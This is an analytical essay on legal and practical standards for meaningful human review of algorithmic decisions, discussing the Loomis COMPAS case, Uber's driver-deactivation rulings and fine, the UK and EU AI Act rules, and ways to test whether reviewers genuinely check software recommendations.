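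Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he couldn't check its accuracy while the maker kept its method secret, because it described groups and not him, and because it took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may consider a score, but may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. They must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

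Any report containing a COMPAS score must now warn the judge in writing that:

- the maker has refused to disclose how the program weighs its factors;
- scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the program disproportionately classes minority offenders as high risk;
- the program compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked its accuracy for Wisconsin;
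- the makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

One use the court permitted is hard to reconcile with the limits it set. Judges may use COMPAS to identify low-risk offenders who would otherwise go to prison and give them an alternative. When a judge does this, a man with a low score avoids prison while an otherwise identical man with a high score does not, so the score has helped determine who is imprisoned.

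### Could anyone detect a breach?

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. There is no obvious test for the difference. There is little point in showing judges a score that never changes a sentence, and whenever the score does change one, it was decisive in that case.

The majority answered that the other factors must be enough to support the sentence by themselves. But Loomis faced a maximum of seventeen and a half years, and an appeal court would accept many sentences within that range. Suppose a judge would have chosen four years in prison without the score but chooses six because of it. If the offender's record could justify either, the judge can truthfully cite the record, and nobody else will know that the score added two years.

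A defendant who suspects this has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on something improper, and the judge is the main witness. Loomis's trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. The judge may have been right, since Loomis's lawyer said he wouldn't have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But nobody can be sure what they would have decided without a score they have already seen, and a judge defending a sentence has a reason to say that the score made no difference.

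An experiment could provide good evidence that judges were breaking the rule across many cases. Suppose officials removed the scores from a random half of reports, and judges imprisoned 60% of high scorers without seeing the score and 70% after seeing it. The score would then account for about ten of every 70 prison sentences in the second group. But each of those 70 prisoners could show only a one-in-seven chance that the score had led to his imprisonment, far below the standard of proof.

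Override rates aren't useful here because COMPAS doesn't recommend a sentence that a judge could depart from. But Wisconsin's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with about 10% of the scores, and the court presented this as an example for judges to follow.

The warnings are also of limited help to a judge trying to interpret the score. A judge learns from them that the score may be inaccurate, but not how often people with a given score reoffend or how far to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS works, and that her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from its maker. She wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. That record would at least show what the judge knew about the score, though not how the score affected the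 sentence.

### Uber's risk team in Kraków

In the Netherlands, a court put the burden of proof on the organisation. A group of British drivers and one Portuguese driver brought three cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, asking for their own personal data and an explanation of decisions about them. In March 2021, a court in Amsterdam found that Ola had made automated decisions about its drivers. The drivers' lawyer said that, to his knowledge, no court had previously found that workers were subject to automated decisions, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2021). But the court accepted that people at Uber had reviewed the decisions to dismiss drivers for fraud.

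The reviewers mattered to Uber's defence because the drivers' claim to an explanation of the logic depended on the decisions being automated. If a token reviewer had been enough to defeat that claim, the drivers would have lost the explanation without gaining a genuine review.

According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that its software detected signs of fraud and that two members of its risk team in Kraków, Poland, then examined the case. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the earlier finding because Uber hadn't shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers.

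WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) summarises the reasons. Uber had dismissed the drivers without speaking to them or hearing their side. It also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. The court found that Uber, which had the records, had failed to prove that its staff in Kraków had used their judgement. It didn't establish what the staff did. In Loomis's case, the burden of proof fell on him instead, and he lost because he couldn't prove that a judge had misused a score.

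Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers in this case. In the other two rulings, the court ordered Uber to explain how it automatically allocated and priced rides, and Ola to explain the scores it gave drivers for their earnings and likelihood of fraud. Trade secrets did not justify withholding such information, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

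The drivers still had trouble getting their explanations. The court had ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the dismissals and, at an aggregate level, their weights, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. In October 2023, a lower court found that Uber hadn't complied in the case of two drivers. The €584,000 penalty was to grow by €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

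### The fine of August 2026

A much larger penalty came from a separate complaint that a French human rights group brought in 2020 for more than 170 Uber drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, announced that its Dutch counterpart had fined Uber €824,990,000. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low ratings, with no human involvement.

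Uber is appealing. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters). It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The authority based the amount on Uber's worldwide turnover. PPC Land calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) that the fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

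Drawing lessons from the fine, Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, advises companies to give reviewers the authority to disagree, the reasons for each result and enough time. The advice is sensible, but the fine doesn't directly support it, because the regulator found that there was no reviewer. The 2023 ruling is a better guide to what counts as too little review. Under the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025, which PPC Land describes, reviewers must also have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when the case warrants it.

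The EU has since gone further for platform workers. A 2024 directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It can still be hard to prove that a person really made the decision, since a company could comply on paper by having employees approve whatever the software decides.

### The UK's statutory test

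Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone deciding whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations listing cases that do or don't count as meaningful human involvement.

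The UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI, written under the earlier law, sets out what meaningful review involves. Reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they must weigh and interpret it, considering all the available data and other relevant factors. If they routinely agree with the software and can't show that they really assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as fully automated. An engineer who confirms two hundred scores a day would probably fail this test, even if her employer called her a consultant.

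The Act also changes what happens when an organisation fails the test. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions except in a few situations. The new rule generally permits them unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Companies therefore have less reason to appoint a token reviewer, because they can openly let the software decide. But applicants lose some protection, since their first human contact may come only after a refusal, from an employee who already knows what the software decided.

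### What Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides the work of overseeing high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer before anyone uses the system. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, hiring, managing workers and many kinds of policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

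Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do this must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse it;
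- stop the system safely.

Some of these measures are built into the system, and others are steps that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Breaching either article can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

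Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but the duty it attaches is weak. A provider has to enable people to remain aware of the bias, and a paragraph in the manual might be enough. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that this puts too little emphasis on causes such as the system's design and the circumstances of its use, and that awareness is hard to enforce. A hospital can train a radiologist to recognise the bias and then give her too many scans to have time to apply that training. Article 26 requires the hospital to support her, but neither article specifies how many errors a competent overseer should catch.

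### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that better wording can't fix such laws. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep the discretion to override it, and others require "meaningful" human input.

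His first objection is that people often can't do what these policies require. An official can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions with a superficial check. Officials who are given discretion follow some wrong recommendations and override some correct ones. In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people who used a risk score to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court did worse than the score alone. They couldn't judge how accurate the score was, and their responses to it raised their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. Explanations don't reliably help, because they can make people trust a wrong answer more.

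His second objection follows from the first. If the oversight doesn't work, a policy that relies on it gives what he calls a "false sense of security". An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial tool because a human will supposedly catch its mistakes, so nobody has to settle whether the tool is good enough to use. In *Loomis*, for example, the court had serious doubts about COMPAS's accuracy and fairness, yet it allowed judges to see the scores because it expected them to use their discretion and read the warnings.

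The same policy also shifts blame to the official. When something goes wrong, the maker can say that its product only gives advice, and the agency can say that an official made the final decision. That decision is the most visible one, but the official usually didn't choose the tool, its threshold or the caseload. Green concludes that legally required human oversight can create a moral crumple zone.

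He would instead bar an agency from using an algorithm until it has justified doing so. In the first stage, the agency has to justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all, and produce evidence that any proposed oversight works. If it claims that caseworkers will catch the errors, it must test whether they do. If they don't, it has to drop the tool or defend using it without that safeguard. In the second stage, the public and its representatives review the justification and decide whether to approve the tool for use.

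In the bridge example, Green's rule would require the road authority to show that engineers who review two hundred scores a day can spot the wrong ones. A week's trial on old cases with known outcomes would provide some evidence. The authority would have to face the result before an accident rather than in a later inquiry.

The proposal is strong on the burden of proof but less convincing on who should judge the evidence. A legislature or public meeting may approve a popular tool despite poor results. Green wrote about governments, so his second stage doesn't easily extend to Uber or a private insurer. His evidence also doesn't show that removing the reviewer would be better. The radiologists in the German PRAIM study, for example, found more cancers with the software's help while rejecting more than half of its safety-net alerts. A reviewer may also be useful for reasons other than accuracy.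 If software flags a driver for fraud, the driver can explain an unusual detour to a reviewer who is willing to listen and able to reverse the decision.

### When oversight can work

Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence but conclude that the law should specify the conditions for good oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, proposes four. The overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, the self-control to act on her own judgement, and intentions that fit the role. Chiodo and colleagues adopt these conditions but add that the design of the whole arrangement matters, since a system might, for example, collect a person's answers and then not use them.

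The first three conditions closely resemble the usual conditions for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is an effective overseer exactly when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. So if it would be unfair to blame a reviewer for an error because she couldn't have known about it or stopped it, she wasn't an effective safeguard against it.

The word "enough" is hard to apply. The bridge engineer knows something about every hanger, but nobody can tell whether she knows enough without checking how many errors she catches. If "enough" means whatever amount makes her effective, the conditions describe success but don't help anyone predict it.

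Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding goals. In handover, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the human finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the human corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, so that human and machine together do better than either alone. The weak judges in Douer and Meyer's rectangle experiments failed to reach synergy with a strong machine.

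Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. A radiologist who corrects one report provides real-time oversight. A developer who notices falling accuracy and retrains the model provides systemic oversight, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. This answers part of Green's criticism, since the last reviewer no longer has to catch everything. The division also makes it easier to see who failed. If VioGén's formula consistently underrates some kind of threat, someone with thousands of cases can discover the pattern, which a police officer can't do from a single case.

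Real-time review becomes impractical when software takes dozens of small actions an hour. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss an AI secretary that sorts messages, drafts replies and arranges meetings in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Its user can't approve every action without losing the benefit of delegation. They propose that she set rules and limits in advance, specify when the software must ask her, and revise the rules after inspecting what it did. In return, she would have to answer for its actions even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This duty requires her to give reasons, but it doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation.

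### Tying fault to control

A signature can mislead a civil court about who should pay. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents a proposal by the legal scholar Marnie Silva Urdaneta, who compares Spain and France. She would have courts ask whether the person who signed had a material ability to control the process and used it. Control requires access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it and the power to intervene. Records of what happened are evidence of control, not a fifth condition.

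Under this test, an engineer who never opened her own inspection report could be at fault, while one who had no report and only five seconds to decide probably wouldn't be. Articles 14 and 26 could help a court decide how much care to expect, but breaching them wouldn't by itself create liability. The injured person would still have to prove that poor oversight caused the harm or, in some cases, that it deprived them of a chance to avoid it.

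The proposal protects reviewers from becoming moral crumple zones, but it could make the victim's case harder. If the reviewer had no control, liability doesn't pass automatically to her employer or the software's maker. The court must find out which of them controlled the conditions that mattered, and the victim rarely has the records that would show this. Rules on disclosure and the burden of proof, like those that decided the Uber case, would therefore matter as much as the four conditions.

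### Testing the reviewer

Several measures could show whether a reviewer is checking a system's recommendations or just approving them. The override rate is the easiest to collect, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the overrides. Suppose that 5% of a system's yes-or-no recommendations are wrong. The table compares having no reviewer, a careful reviewer, and a reviewer who overrides one recommendation in twenty at random.

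| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Careful | 80% | 1% | 4.95% | 1.95% |
| Random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |

The two reviewers have almost the same override rate, but the careful one removes more than half of the errors and the random one nearly doubles them. If a regulator demanded a minimum override rate, staff could meet it with random or trivial changes. Even the careful reviewer can become harmful if the system improves. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong and she keeps the same habits, she corrects 0.8% of all cases and introduces errors in 0.99%, raising the error rate from 1% to 1.19%. This is one reason Green wants evidence for the particular combination of tool and staff, and why an institution should repeat the test after an update.

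Recording the time spent on each case can reveal reviews too short to be genuine, like those reported at Cigna, but a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. Logging which documents she opened is somewhat better, but she can click through them without reading. Once managers set a minimum time, recorded times will probably cluster just above it.

Planted errors test the reviewer more directly. The institution inserts cases with recommendations it knows are wrong, counts how many the reviewer catches, and corrects the rest before they affect anyone. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The UK regulator has also suggested feeding in misleading data that should make a reviewer disagree with the software.

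Testing reviewers with planted errors requires a fair number of cases. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors might still miss up to about 14% of such errors, since someone with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. An institution can also make the test easy by planting absurd errors, warning staff when it will take place or choosing its best reviewers. Even a test run in good faith may overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work, because people look harder when they meet errors often. The test also leaves out any kind of error that its designers haven't thought of.

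An outside auditor could reduce the cheating by choosing which errors to plant and when. The auditor would also need to have experts re-examine a random sample of ordinary cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the software, because planted errors don't show how often she overrides a correct recommendation. If she catches few of the planted errors, the auditor still has to find out why. She might catch far more if she had half the caseload or if her manager stopped asking her to justify every disagreement.
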